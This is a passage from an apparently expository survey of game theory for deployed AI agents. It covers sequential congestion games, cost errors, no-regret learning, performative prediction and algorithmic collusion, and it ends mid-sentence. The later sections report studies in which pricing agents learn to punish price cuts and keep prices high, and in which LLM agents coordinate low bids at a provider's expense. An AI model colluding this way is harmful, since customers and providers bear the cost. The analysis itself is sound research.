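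Partial lookahead can also lead to an unstable outcome when agents have different options from one another. Suppose an agent can use a private machine for 1 or split the 1.33 cost of a shared machine, whose only other user arrives last. Unless the agent looks ahead to that last arrival, it picks the private machine and would later pay less by switching. Groenland and Schäfer show that in such games without ties, only full lookahead guarantees a stable outcome.

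### Many farsighted agents on congested resources

Foresight solves the problem in the earlier two-server example, where the flexible agent arrived first and took the only server the second agent could use. The flexible agent predicts that the second agent will have to join it, so it takes the other server. If the second agent can be pushed away, the flexible agent doesn't have this reason to leave that server free.

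de Jong and Uetz (2019), in *The Sequential Price of Anarchy for Affine Congestion Games with Few Players*, give an example with three resources that cost each user 1, 1 and 2 times the number of users. Agent 1 can use either of the cheap resources, and agent 2 can use the second cheap one or the expensive one. If agent 1 takes the resource they have in common, agent 2 gains nothing by joining it and may take the expensive one. The total is then 3 instead of 2. Slightly lower costs on the last two resources make this the only farsighted outcome.

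For costs that rise linearly, possibly from a fixed starting cost, the worst ratios are:

| Number of agents | Worst stable state | Farsighted newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2.65 |
| $n$, for large $n$ | 2.5 | at least of order $\sqrt n$ |

The figures for two and three agents are from de Jong and Uetz, and the figure for four is from van den Bosse (2021), in *Computing the Sequential Price of Anarchy of Affine Congestion Games*. Sequential play with foresight still improves on the worst stable state when two agents differ in size, but van den Bosse, Uetz and Walter (2022) find in *Exact Price of Anarchy for Weighted Congestion Games with Two Players* that the improvement vanishes as the difference grows.

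The last row comes from *The Inefficiency of Nash and Subgame Perfect Equilibria for Network Routing* (Correa, de Jong and colleagues, 2019). It shows that foresight can lead to far worse outcomes than myopic arrival, for which the ratio never exceeds 4.24 at these costs. In the paper's construction, all agents travel through $x$ stages, each with many parallel links. Using a link costs an agent $1/x$ times the number of agents on it, so an agent that used one unshared link per stage would have a total cost of 1. Instead, each agent follows a plan that uses $\sqrt x$ links in every stage and shares each link with $\sqrt x - 1$ others, for a total cost of $x$.

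The agents keep to this wasteful plan because later agents would punish a deviation. If an agent takes fewer links, its successors crowd onto those links until its cost is at least $x$ anyway. Each punisher joins it in only one stage and has a cost slightly below 2. A punisher that refused would have a cost of at least 2, because later agents would break ties by choosing links that it uses. The punishment takes place within a single round of choices, unlike the punishments in repeated play that a later section describes.

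Correa and colleagues concede that the construction may seem unrealistic. The ratio passes 4.24 only with hundreds of agents, and the same game also has an optimal farsighted outcome. For agents with the same start and destination, it is an open question whether the ratio can also grow without limit when there are no ties. The examples with two agents and with five jobs show that foresight can lead to some waste even without ties.

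Ties are also more common in computing than in many other settings. A cloud provider may offer hundreds of identical servers at one price, although response times seldom match exactly. Groenland and Schäfer note that with two identical servers and three agents, the later agents can always make the first agent's server the busier one. A known convention for breaking ties can help. They prove that when agents only want to match others' choices and all break ties the same way, any amount of lookahead leads to the best outcome.

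### What an agent would need to know

Groenland and Schäfer point out that an agent can expand the full tree of possibilities only if it knows its successors, their options and their preferences. If there are ties, it must also guess how each successor will break them. In practice an agent may know this only for the next few arrivals, if at all.

How much an agent can lose from an error depends on the price of the shared machine. If the machine costs 1.10, a farsighted first agent needs only one follower, and the follower can be myopic, since it would pay 0.55 instead of 1. Joining lowers the first agent's expected cost if the chance of a follower is above 18%. If the machine costs 4.50, a myopic agent joins only when four others have already joined, so the first four agents must all look ahead and rely on one another to do so. If the first agent joins and the second turns out to be myopic,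 the first may be left paying 4.50 alone.

The calculation is another obstacle. Twenty agents choosing among five servers can produce about 95 trillion combinations. Paes Leme and colleagues prove that finding the farsighted outcome is PSPACE-complete, both for general congestion games and for scheduling jobs whose running times differ between machines. Their proof builds logic circuits out of jobs and machines, so that predicting the outcome means solving a long puzzle of alternating moves. Correa and colleagues show that the problem is NP-hard even for two agents choosing routes through a network. A small fixed $k$ avoids most of this work, since looking three arrivals deep with five servers means checking 125 combinations.

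*Price of Anarchy of Multi-Stage Machine Scheduling Games* (Chen and Huang, 2025) assumes myopic agents, partly because real ones have limited computing power. The agents are jobs that pass through several stages, each with its own set of identical machines, and at every stage a job takes the machine with the least work waiting. The last job finishes in less than three times the optimal time, however many stages there are. With a single stage of $m$ identical machines, the limit is $2 - 1/m$ times the optimal time, the same as for farsighted jobs.

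An operator that launches its own agents in sequence has most of the information it needs to anticipate later ones, because it sets their order and goals. When agents have different owners, a provider could reduce the need for prediction by letting them sign up for the 4.50 machine on the condition that at least five do. A myopic agent could then accept with no risk of paying more than 0.90.

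## Agents that err or keep learning after deployment

The agents in the previous sections knew the exact waiting time and price of each option. A real agent estimates these from its own measurements, so it may judge a server to be 1% slower or faster than it is. One such error does little harm, but an agent's mistaken move changes the conditions for others, and many small losses may add up.

### Small errors in perceived costs

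Balcan, Blum and Mansour, in *The Price of Uncertainty*, let an opponent distort every cost by a factor of up to $1+\varepsilon$ in either direction, with new distortions at every step. The opponent also decides who moves next, and that agent responds to the distorted costs. The price of uncertainty is the largest possible value of

$$\frac{SC(S_t)}{SC(S_0)},$$

where $S_0$ is any starting state and $S_t$ is any state that the agents can reach from it. The distortions can also stand for real fluctuations in cost, since agents react to both in the same way.

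When agents make no errors, every move lowers the potential, which in cost sharing keeps the social cost from rising by more than a factor of $H(n)$. An agent that errs can raise the potential slightly with a move, and there may be no limit on how many such moves follow one another.

Suppose a single agent has to cross 20 stages, each with a choice of two links. One link in every stage costs 1. The other costs 1.01 in the first stage, 1.02 in the second and 1.04 in the third, with the extra cost doubling at each stage. If we write 0 for the lower-cost link and 1 for the higher-cost link, with the first stage as the lowest digit, every route is a binary number, and counting up by one adds exactly 0.01 to the true cost. Misjudging link costs by 1% is enough to make the next route appear to cost less. The agent can therefore make about a million moves that each appear to lower its cost, while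 its true cost rises from 20 to about 10,500.

This agent accepts any route that looks better than its current one. If it always took the route that looked best, it would never end up more than about 2% above the minimum of 20. An agent that only tries small changes to its current plan is therefore at much greater risk than one that compares all its options.

Comparing all options doesn't always help when several agents share costs. Balcan and colleagues show this with a single erratic agent that moves without regard to its own cost. In a small version, ten agents share a server that costs 10, so each pays 1, and each also has a private server that costs 9. Eight helpers, also selfish, start on the first agent's private server. Each helper can use any of the private servers or its own fallback machine, which costs between 1.11 and 5. The starting total cost is 19.

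1. The erratic agent joins the helpers. The first agent would now pay 0.90 on its private server, so it leaves the shared one.
2. The erratic agent visits the fallback machines in turn. Each helper can now split the cost of its machine and moves there, which leaves the first agent alone and paying 9.
3. The erratic agent goes to the second agent's private server, the helpers follow it there, and the same thing happens again.

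After ten rounds, every agent is on its own private server and the total is 90. No agent gains by returning alone to the shared server for 10. With $n$ agents, the total rises from $2n-1$ to $n(n-1)$. The example depends on the order of moves, because an agent that got another turn before the shared server was empty would go straight back to it.

An extra user can at most halve what the others pay. Errors of 41% in either direction can have the same effect, so they can do as much damage. For smaller errors of size $\varepsilon$, Balcan and colleagues construct cases with $n$ agents in which the cost rises by a factor on the order of $\varepsilon\sqrt n/\log(1/\varepsilon)$. With a million agents and 1% errors, this is only about 2, ignoring constant factors.

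Their other theorems give very different limits from game to game:

| Game | Errors | Largest rise in social cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cost sharing on 20 links, at least 20 agents for each pair of endpoints | 10% | at most 3.2 times |
| Congestion with linear costs, agents move in random order | up to 3% | at most 25 times, on average |
| Identical machines, load on the busiest | 10% | at most 2.2 times |
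| Two machines, 100 jobs whose running times differ between them | 10% | can reach 94 times |

Cost sharing is safer in the first row because many agents have the same needs. An agent can always use a path that others like it already use, and when many do, the average cost per agent is low. A best response therefore never opens expensive new links. The random order matters in the second row because, when the social cost is far above the optimum, a randomly chosen agent's best response lowers the potential by more than the errors can raise it.

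All these figures assume that an opponent chooses the errors. Balcan and colleagues leave open how much the results improve when errors are random, which is probably closer to ordinary measurement noise. If copies of one agent all misread the same status page, their errors might be closer to the worst case.

### Learning without regret

Agents can also change how they choose. An agent that uses the same servers every day can learn from how long it waited. The usual minimum standard for such learning is that the agent should have no regret. If $L(s,t)$ is what strategy $s$ would have cost in round $t$, and the agent played $s^t$, its regret after $T$ rounds is

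$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} L(s^t,t) \;-\; \min_{s^*}\sum_{t=1}^{T} L(s^*,t).$$

A no-regret rule makes the average, $R_T/T$, fall to zero or below, whatever the other agents do.

The three agents that keep switching servers in unison, for example, alternate between waiting 3 and 6 seconds, an average of 4.5. An agent that stayed on server A while the other two kept switching would alternate between waiting 3 seconds and 1 second, an average of 2. Each agent therefore has a regret of 2.5 seconds per round, and a no-regret learner would eventually stop behaving this way.

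No-regret learners may never settle on a state, but many price-of-anarchy bounds still hold for their average cost. According to Lykouris, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Learning and Efficiency in Games with Dynamic Population*, Tim Roughgarden observed in 2009 that many proofs of these bounds rest on one property, which he called smoothness. A game is $(\lambda,\mu)$-smooth, with $\mu<1$, if

$$\sum_i C_i(s_i^*,s_{-i}) \;\le\; \lambda\,SC(s^*) + \mu\,SC(s)$$

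for every state $s$, where $s^*$ is the optimum. Each term on the left is what agent $i$ would pay if it alone switched to its part of the optimum.

Congestion games with linear costs have this property with $\lambda=5/3$ and $\mu=1/3$. This follows from the inequality $o(k+1)\le k^2/3+5o^2/3$, which gave the bound of 5/2 for stable states. Now suppose that the agents play for many rounds without regret. On average, each pays no more than it would have paid by playing its part of the optimum every time. If we add this up over the agents and apply smoothness in every round, we get

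$$\overline{SC} \;\le\; \tfrac53\,SC(s^*) + \tfrac13\,\overline{SC},$$

where $\overline{SC}$ is the average social cost. The average is therefore at most 5/2 times the optimum, as it is in a stable state. The proof needs only one fixed alternative for each agent, so it doesn't matter whether the state keeps changing. If each agent still has an average regret of $r$, the limit rises by $3nr/2$.

The argument extends a game's price of anarchy to no-regret learning, however high that price is. In cost-sharing games, agents that stay on an expensive link forever have no regret, because each would have paid more by switching on its own. No-regret learning therefore can't guarantee a total cost below $n$ times the optimum in these games.

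### Learners that come and go

The proof above also assumes that the same agents play throughout. Lykouris and colleagues instead let each agent leave after every round with probability $p$, so an agent stays for $1/p$ rounds on average. An adversary picks each replacement, and nobody announces the changes.

Ordinary no-regret learning is too weak when newcomers change the environment. Suppose server A gives a loss of 0 per round and server B a loss of 1. After a thousand rounds, newcomers crowd onto A and the losses swap for another thousand. A learner that relies on its early experience may stay on A throughout, for a total loss of 1,000. Staying on B would have given the same total, so the learner has no regret overall, but its regret over the second thousand rounds is 1,000.

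Lykouris and colleagues therefore require low adaptive regret, which means low regret over every stretch of rounds. The best rule they cite would keep expected regret in the second thousand rounds below about 180. Such rules give less weight to old experience. Most of them also require the waiting time that every option would have given in each past round, and an agent that sees only its own waiting time lacks this information.

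In their proof, Lykouris and colleagues compare the learners with a nearly optimal assignment in which each agent's part rarely changes. The optimum would be a poor benchmark because replacing one agent can change everyone's part in it. To show that a more stable assignment exists, they use algorithms from differential privacy, a field that designs computations whose output hardly depends on any one person's data. Replacing one agent then hardly affects the others' parts. The algorithms are used only in the proof, and the agents never run them.

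For linear costs and $m$ resources, they prove that the total social cost over $T$ rounds is at most $\frac52(1+\eta)$ times the optimum if

$$p \;\le\; \frac{K\,\eta^4}{m^{10}\,\ln T}.$$

$K$ depends on the costs and falls only slowly as the number of agents grows, so the number of replacements per round can grow almost in proportion to the population. If agents instead restarted their learning after every announced change, the tolerable number of changes per round would not grow with the population.

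The constants are very small, though. For 1,000 agents on two identical servers, the formula allows about one replacement in several billion rounds, even with a limit of 5 instead of 2.5. Real systems can probably tolerate far more frequent replacement, but the theorem doesn't show this.

The result for auctions is closer to practical use. Suppose each buyer wants one item, the values differ by at most a factor of two, there are buyers for every item, and there are a thousand possible bids. Buyers who stay for about a million rounds are then together guaranteed an eighth of the best total value, however many buyers there are. An automated bidder in online advertising could plausibly take part in that many auctions.

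### When learners react too strongly

Multiplicative weights, a common learning rule, gives each option a weight and chooses it with probability proportional to that weight. After each round, the rule multiplies each option's weight by $(1-\varepsilon)^{c}$, where $c$ is the option's loss in that round and $\varepsilon$ is the learning rate. The rule has no regret in the long run if the learning rate is small enough for the number of rounds. With a fixed rate, it can fail even in very simple games.

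Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The Route to Chaos in Routing Games*, study traffic of size $N$ on two routes. The delay on each route is proportional to its traffic, with factors $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The traffic consists of very many small agents that all update at once with the same rate. If a share $x_t$ uses the first route in round $t$, the share in the next round is

$$x_{t+1} = \frac{x_t}{x_t+(1-x_t)\,e^{a(x_t-b)}}, \qquad a=(\alpha+\beta)\,N\ln\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}, \qquad b=\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

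The share $b$ is both the equilibrium and the optimum, so the price of anarchy is 1. But if $a$ exceeds $2/(b(1-b))$, the learners move away from $b$ even when they start close to it.

Let $\alpha=\beta=1$ and the learning rate be 1%, so that the stable state is an even split. The threshold load is then about 398. At a load of 300, if the first route starts with 60% of the traffic, its share goes to 45% in the next round, then 52% and 49%, and the split soon evens out. At a load of 600, its share goes from 60% to 31%, 82%, 9% and 93%, and ends up alternating between about 7% and 93%. The average delay is then 522 instead of 300, or 1.74 times the optimum. As the load grows, this ratio approaches 2, the worst possible value for two equal routes.

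A learning rate of 1% is less cautious than it sounds, because all the agents react to the same difference in delay between the routes, and that difference grows with the load.

If the stable split is uneven, a high enough load leads to chaos. The traffic can then follow cycles of every length. There are also uncountably many starting points from which any two paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close and move apart, so forecasting the traffic is practically impossible. Chotibut and colleagues extend their results to more than two routes, delays that rise more steeply with traffic, finite numbers of agents, and agents that differ.

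The average share on each route is exactly $b$, even in the chaotic cases, so an operator who looked only at average traffic would see a balanced system. The result doesn't contradict the smoothness bound, because the learners have regret. At a load of 600, an agent that stayed on one route would have an average delay of 300 instead of 522.

Shrinking the rate over time eventually restores stability, but this can take a long time. If the rate in round $t$ is $1/\sqrt t$, the example drops below the threshold after about $N^2/16$ rounds. With one update per second, that is about six hours for a load of 600 and seven years for a load of 60,000. If the load also grows in proportion to $\sqrt t$, the system can stay chaotic forever. Shrinking rates also work poorly when the population changes, because agents need to keep responding to newcomers.

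Agents could instead divide each delay by the largest possible delay before learning from it. $a$ then no longer depends on the load, and the two-route system stays stable at any size. Chotibut and colleagues object that this only hides the problem, because regret that looks small relative to a city's worst traffic jam may still be enormous. The objection matters little in the two-route example, because a small imbalance would halve about every 140 rounds. But the agents would need to know the highest possible load to do the division.

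The problem also appears in simulations. Chotibut and colleagues cite simulations by Anuja Appavoo, Seth Gilbert and Kian-Lee Tan in which 20 devices choose among three wireless networks. Multiplicative weights and a variant of it failed to settle and did worse than simple greedy choice.

### A newcomer trained on past data

An agent that keeps learning after deployment usually starts with a policy trained on data collected from the environment before it arrived. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that such a policy tends to undermine itself because others respond to it in ways that change the patterns it learned to exploit.

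They describe the environment by how its state changes and what rewards it gives. A learning problem has endogenous non-stationarity if deploying a policy $\pi$ changes either of these through the responses of other agents. Seasonal changes in demand don't count, because they would happen anyway. The train-test-deploy gap is

$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = J_{\text{train}}(\pi) - J_{\text{deploy}}(\pi),$$

where $J_{\text{train}}$ is the policy's performance in the environment as the old data describe it, and $J_{\text{deploy}}$ is its performance once others have responded. A policy is self-undermining if the change that would most improve $J_{\text{train}}$ makes $J_{\text{deploy}}$ worse.

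Suppose a crawler chooses how many pages to request per second. In the old data nobody blocks requests, so a rate of $\theta$ yields $\theta$ pages. After deployment, the site blocks a share $\theta/10$ of the requests, and the yield is $\theta(1-\theta/10)$. The crawler gets 1.6 pages at a rate of 2, 2.5 at a rate of 5, and 1.6 at a rate of 8, where the old data would predict 8. Raising the rate always widens the gap between the predicted and actual yield, but it reduces the actual yield only above a rate of 5.

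Trivedi and colleagues sketch a proof that policies can be self-undermining in general. They split the effect of a policy change into a direct part, with everyone else's behaviour fixed, and an indirect part that works through the others' responses. They argue that the indirect part outweighs the direct one if the direct part is positive, the others' adaptation harms the newcomer, and the responses are strong enough.

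This is correct if the responses go in the harmful direction, but it follows mostly from the assumptions. Better exploitation plausibly provokes stronger responses for the crawler, but the proof assumes strong responses.

Other agents' responses can also help the newcomer. In the earlier chain of moves on three servers, the newcomer's wait fell from 6 seconds to 3 when an incumbent moved away. In cost sharing, others may follow the newcomer and lower its price. The gap is negative in both cases. Whether a policy undermines itself therefore depends on the game, not just on whether agents compete for a shared resource.

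Much of the paper's evidence also concerns something other than the gap. The paper opens with an imagined evening in 2027, when competing reservation systems make phantom bookings and leave fully booked restaurants half empty. The appendix collects real cases, such as drivers who rely on satellite navigation and form weaker mental maps, and insurers that set premiums by monitoring how people drive. These cases show that people and institutions adapt to deployed systems, but mostly don't show that the systems then did worse at their own task. Monitored drivers may drive more safely, which benefits the insurer, and pricing algorithms can profit from adapting to one another. The clearest match for the gap is a study of electricity grids in which many devices respond to the same price signal at once and destabilise the supply.

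Trivedi and colleagues also warn that a newcomer can move a system from a good stable state to a bad one that is hard to leave. Their paper supports this warning less firmly than the cost-sharing theorems do, which prove that a few badly timed arrivals and departures can have this effect.

Trivedi and colleagues give three reasons why developers may not be able to predict how others will respond to a new system and train for those responses: old data contain no examples of a world with the system in it, others may respond to the predictions themselves, and there are too many combinations of behaviour to model. They propose testing policies against counterparts that adapt. Their argument is strong against trying to predict everything before launch, but weaker against a developer who launches, observes and retrains.

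### When retraining converges

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study this process for models whose predictions affect what they predict. A model with parameters $\theta$ leads to data with distribution $\mathcal D(\theta)$, and the developer repeatedly fits the next model to the data that the last one produced:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta),$$

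where $\ell$ is the loss. A model is performatively stable if retraining returns the same model. On its own data it has no gap left to close. Trivedi and colleagues present their framework as an extension of this one to sequences of decisions and several strategic agents.

Suppose an assistant forecasts the wait at a service, and users who hear a long forecast stay away. The actual wait is 10 minutes minus $k$ times the forecast, and each retraining sets the forecast to the last actual wait. If $k=0.5$ and the first forecast is 10 minutes, the next forecasts are 5, 7.5 and 6.25 minutes, and they approach 6.67, where the forecast equals the actual wait. If $k=1$, the forecasts alternate between 10 and 0 minutes forever.

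Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$k<\frac{\gamma}{\beta},$$

where $k$ now limits how far the data can shift for a given change in the model. The loss must curve upwards at a rate of at least $\gamma$ everywhere, and its gradient may change at a rate of at most $\beta$ as the model or the data change. For the squared error in the forecasting example, $\gamma/\beta=1$, which is exactly where the forecasts stop converging. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, stresses that there is no guarantee if any one of these conditions fails. Large neural networks don't meet the condition on curvature, so the theorem doesn't cover language models.

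A stable model also need not be the best one. In an example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues, a model predicts coin flips after seeing one of two signals, and its forecast shifts the odds slightly in the direction it predicts. Retraining leads to a forecast of 75% heads after the first signal, and the coin then lands heads 75% of the time. A forecast of 83% would raise the true figure to only 77%, but its squared error would be slightly lower because the coin would be more predictable. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie close together when the loss curves strongly enough, the loss doesn't change too sharply with the data, and the data don't change too sharply with the model.

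Khorsandi, Gupta, Mofakhami and colleagues (2024) prove in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that retraining on data from several past deployments converges for a broader class of problems than retraining on only the latest data. In the forecasting example with $k=1$, a developer who averaged the last two sets of data would forecast 10, 0, 5, 7.5 and 3.75 minutes, and later forecasts would settle at 5.

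All these results assume that a given model always produces the same data. This assumption fails where history matters, as in cost sharing, where the same newcomer can face different prices depending on who joined earlier.

The threshold also becomes easier to cross as more learners arrive. If several assistants forecast the same wait, each with $k=0.3$, their effects add up to 0.9 with three assistants and 1.2 with four. When all of them retrain at once, three assistants converge, but four do not. If the four start with forecasts of 5 minutes, they move to 4, then 5.2, then 3.76, and the swings keep growing. Adding the fourth assistant destabilises the system even though each assistant would pass a stability test on its own.

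Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, prove a related result for agents that predict the same outcome with linear models and improve them in small steps. The agents reach the optimum if their learning rates are small enough relative to their combined influence. But for any fixed rates, their behavior can become chaotic once that influence is large enough. In some settings, adding agents beyond a certain number is enough to cause this, no matter how slowly each one learns.

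In the forecasting example, the assistants can avoid the problem by taking turns to retrain. If four assistants start with forecasts of 5 minutes and retrain one after another, their forecasts move to 4, 4.3, 4.51 and 4.66, and then all approach 4.55. This works for any number of assistants with $k$ below 1, provided that each one sees the effect of the last change before it retrains.

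## Learned agents that reward and punish one another over time

A no-regret learner compares its results with those of a fixed strategy as if the other agents would have acted the same either way. The comparison therefore leaves out how the others would have responded to the fixed strategy, which matters when agents meet repeatedly because each can base its next choice on what the others did before.

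Suppose two of the earlier assistants share an API, and each can either hold back or flood it with requests. The prisoner's dilemma in Kang (2026), *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, fits this case. If both hold back, each gains 3. If only one floods, it gains 5 and the other loses 5. If both flood, each gets 0. In a single round, each assistant does better by flooding, whatever the other does, so the only stable state is for both to flood.

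In a repeated game, a strategy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. Suppose both assistants hold back until the other floods, and then flood forever. Let the discount factor $\delta$ be the weight of each round relative to the one before it, or simply the chance that there will be another round. An assistant that always holds back expects $3+3\delta+3\delta^2+\dots=3/(1-\delta)$. One that floods gets 5 now and nothing afterwards. Cooperation therefore pays if

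$$\frac{3}{1-\delta}\ge 5, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad \delta\ge 0.4.$$

The punishment need not last forever. If both assistants flood for three rounds after a violation and then resume holding back, the threshold rises only to about 0.42. With one round of punishment, it is 0.67.

When $\delta$ is high enough, each assistant's rule is a best response to the other's, so the pair of rules is an equilibrium of the repeated game. Flooding in every round is also an equilibrium for every value of $\delta$, so repetition adds possible outcomes without removing the bad one.

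This cooperation can fail if the assistants know which round is the last. Neither then has anything to lose by flooding in that round, and by backward induction neither has a reason to cooperate in any earlier round. Cooperation can also fail if they can't see who did what. A site that receives requests from tens of thousands of addresses can hardly punish the one operator that broke the rules.

### Sellers that learn to keep prices high

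For competing sellers, holding back means not undercutting one another. This cooperation benefits the sellers, but their customers pay higher prices, so a social cost that counted only the sellers would make collusion look like an improvement.

The best-known early simulations are from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Their sellers use Q-learning, a simple form of learning by trial and error. Each seller keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$ of the long-run profit from charging price $a$ after the recent prices $s$. When it has charged $a$, earned $\pi$ and reached the new price history $s'$, it updates the entry:

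$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[\pi+\delta\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right],$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate and sometimes tries another at random. Because $s$ includes the rival's recent prices, a seller can learn to respond differently after a rival has undercut it.

Two such sellers typically settled on prices somewhat below the monopoly level but well above the one-round equilibrium. When one cut its price, the other punished it for a limited time, and both then gradually returned to the high price. They did this without communicating or being instructed to collude. With three or four sellers, collusion was weaker but still substantial.

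High prices alone would not have shown that the sellers had learned to punish. Calvano and colleagues point to older simulations by Waltman and Kaymak, in which myopic sellers with no memory restricted their output even more than far-sighted ones. Sellers without memory can't punish anyone, so they had probably failed to learn the best strategy. The owner of such software would have good reason to replace it, whereas software that colludes by punishing is close to optimal for its owner.

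The main weakness of the simulations is their time scale. Learning took hundreds of thousands of repetitions, although prices began to rise much earlier. At one price change an hour, 300,000 repetitions would take 34 years.

### Petrol stations that adopted pricing software at different times

Petrol stations in Germany have had to report every price change to a public database in real time since 2013. Pricing software that learns from data became widely available to them around 2017, and they adopted it at different times, so the database records a staggered deployment. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) studied its effects in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, using prices from 2016 to 2018.

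Nobody had published a list of adopters, so the researchers inferred adoption from abrupt shifts in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how fast it reacted to a rival. They counted a station as an adopter if the sharpest shifts in at least two of these measures came within four weeks of each other. About 30% of stations qualified, most of them in mid-2017.

A well-run station might both adopt the software early and earn more, which would make the software look more profitable than it is. To address this, Assad and colleagues predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. This works if a brand's decision affects a station's margin only through adoption, which is plausible but hard to check.

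The results depended on who else had adopted:

| Local market | Change in margin after adoption |
|---|---|
| One station, which adopts | no significant change |
| Two stations, one adopts | no change |
| Two stations, both adopt | up 3.2 cents a litre, about 38% |

If the software had merely predicted demand better, stations without local rivals should have gained too. The timing also suggests learning, because where two stations in a market adopted the software, margins began to rise only about a year after both had it. By then, stations in these markets were no more likely to follow a rival's price increase, but they were more likely to match a price cut at once, and a station has little reason to cut its price if it expects its rival to match every cut.

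The estimates changed between versions of the study. An earlier draft by Assad put the rise in margins at 28% in markets with two adopters. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, summarise a later version that used four signs of adoption instead of three and classed only about 20% of stations as adopters. In that version, margins rose by almost 40% in markets of two or three stations where all had adopted, and the estimated average effect of adoption was about 15%, up from about 9%. The published article, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), keeps the main finding that margins in these small markets rise only if all the stations adopt.

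How the software raised margins is less certain. It can't have learned exactly as the simulated sellers did, since even a hundred price changes a day come to only 36,500 a year. Clark and Ershov say that commercial programs start by training on past data, which would save time. Rival stations may also have used the same program, in which case the supplier could have coordinated their prices without the programs learning anything about each other. Clark and Ershov report no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by any of the firms.

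The delay before margins changed is perhaps the most useful finding for anyone deploying agents in stages. A trial with only one adopter, or with two adopters for only a few months, would have found no effect on margins. Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could test pricing algorithms in simulated scenarios before deployment and flag those that punish price cuts. Such tests could miss strategies that an algorithm learns only after a year against its actual rivals.

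### When some sellers do not use an agent

Adoption is rarely complete, so high prices may depend on how agents respond to sellers who set prices by hand. Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025), in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, analyse a market with $N$ sellers and no production costs. In each round, sellers choose prices between 0 and 1, and the seller with the lowest price takes the whole market, or splits it with any sellers who tie. At first, all the sellers use AI agents that play an equilibrium of the repeated game. Then one seller stops using its agent and sets prices by hand, using a no-regret strategy.

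Suppose the agents all charge 1, so each earns $1/N$ per round, and they threaten to charge 0 forever if anyone undercuts. A no-regret seller would soon undercut, and the price would drop to 0. The agents can keep the price higher by threatening to charge $1/N$ instead. A seller that undercuts then earns almost 1 once and slightly less than $1/N$ in every later round. It gains almost nothing over a long period, so the threat still deters an agent that looks ahead. When a no-regret seller undercuts anyway, the price settles near $1/N$.

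Collina and colleagues prove that no threat can do much better than this. If the seller that switches earned at most the median profit, the average market price afterwards is at most

$$\frac{\ln N+1}{N}.$$

The formula is easiest to derive for a seller that earned at most $1/N$. Because the agents were in equilibrium, the seller can't earn more by switching. Because it has no regret, it also earns at least as much as it would have at any fixed price $p$. The other sellers' lowest price can therefore have been above $p$ in at most a share $1/(Np)$ of the rounds, since otherwise charging $p$ throughout would have earned more than $1/N$. If we add up these limits for all prices between 0 and 1, we get

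$$\int_0^1\min\left(1,\frac{1}{Np}\right)dp=\frac{1+\ln N}{N},$$

apart from small terms that vanish over many rounds.

The theorem's limit is about 6% of the highest price with a hundred sellers, 33% with ten and 85% with two, so it gives buyers little protection in the small markets where the petrol study found the largest effects. Margins in those markets did not rise until every station had adopted, but the theory also allows high prices with only one adopter.

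If $M$ sellers switch at once, the limit is $M/e^{M-1}$ times the highest price, regardless of which sellers switch or what strategies the remaining agents use. This is 74% of the highest price for two sellers and 9% for five.

The single-seller result holds only if the agents do not adapt to who has switched. If they know which sellers have switched and change their strategies accordingly, the price can stay high with any number of sellers. Real pricing software might well be able to detect who has switched, since Assad's group identified likely adopters from public prices alone.

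People may also differ from no-regret learners. In laboratory experiments that Collina and colleagues cite, prices rose as more sellers used algorithms, which fits the theory. In one experiment, however, markets with both human and algorithmic sellers had lower prices than markets with only human sellers, because people and algorithms had trouble coordinating.

### Language-model agents in ten-round games

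A pricing program may need a long time to learn a strategy of reward and punishment, but a language model can start with one described in its prompt. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) tested agents based on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in two games.

In the first, agents bid for a resource and receive shares in proportion to their bids. With two agents who each value the whole resource at 2, an agent that bids $x$ against $y$ gets

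$$\frac{2x}{x+y}-x.$$

In the one-round equilibrium, both agents bid 0.5 and each earns 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half the resource but earns 0.9. Agents prompted to maximise only the current round's profit converged on the equilibrium. Agents with a different prompt lowered their bids over ten rounds and approached the best joint outcome. In one run, an agent that had bid 0.1 against the other's 0.2 decided to stay at 0.1 because its profit had already risen from 0.50 to about 0.57.

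The second prompt contained most of the strategy. It said that everyone would gain if all bids fell by the same factor, and suggested bidding far below the equilibrium as a signal, matching low bids, and punishing exploitation. A plainer prompt, which asked only for the highest total profit over all rounds, led to slow changes that depended on the agents' first random moves. The experiments show that the model can carry out a cooperative strategy, but they are weak evidence that it would choose one by itself.

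The word "cooperation" also makes this outcome sound better than it is. Each agent gets the same share of the resource as before, while their combined payment drops from 1 to 0.2. If we count the provider, the low bids create no value and only move money from the provider to the agents.

The second game was a Cournot game, in which two firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. An agent that produces $x$ while the other produces $y$ earns $x(15-x-y)$. In the one-round equilibrium both produce 5 and earn 25 each, but if both produced 3.75 they would earn about 28.1 each. The agents started at 5. One cut its output to 4 in the second round and then to 3.75. The other followed, and both were producing 3.75 by round 5.

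Yao and colleagues then changed the opponent's output to test how the agent would respond. When they raised the opponent's output to 5.625, the best response to 3.75, the agent raised its own to 5. After they cut the opponent's output to 2.5 in the next round, the agent went back to 3.75.

They summarise this behaviour by asking how much weight an agent would have to place on the other's profit to choose the output it did. In the absence of punishment, the weight is

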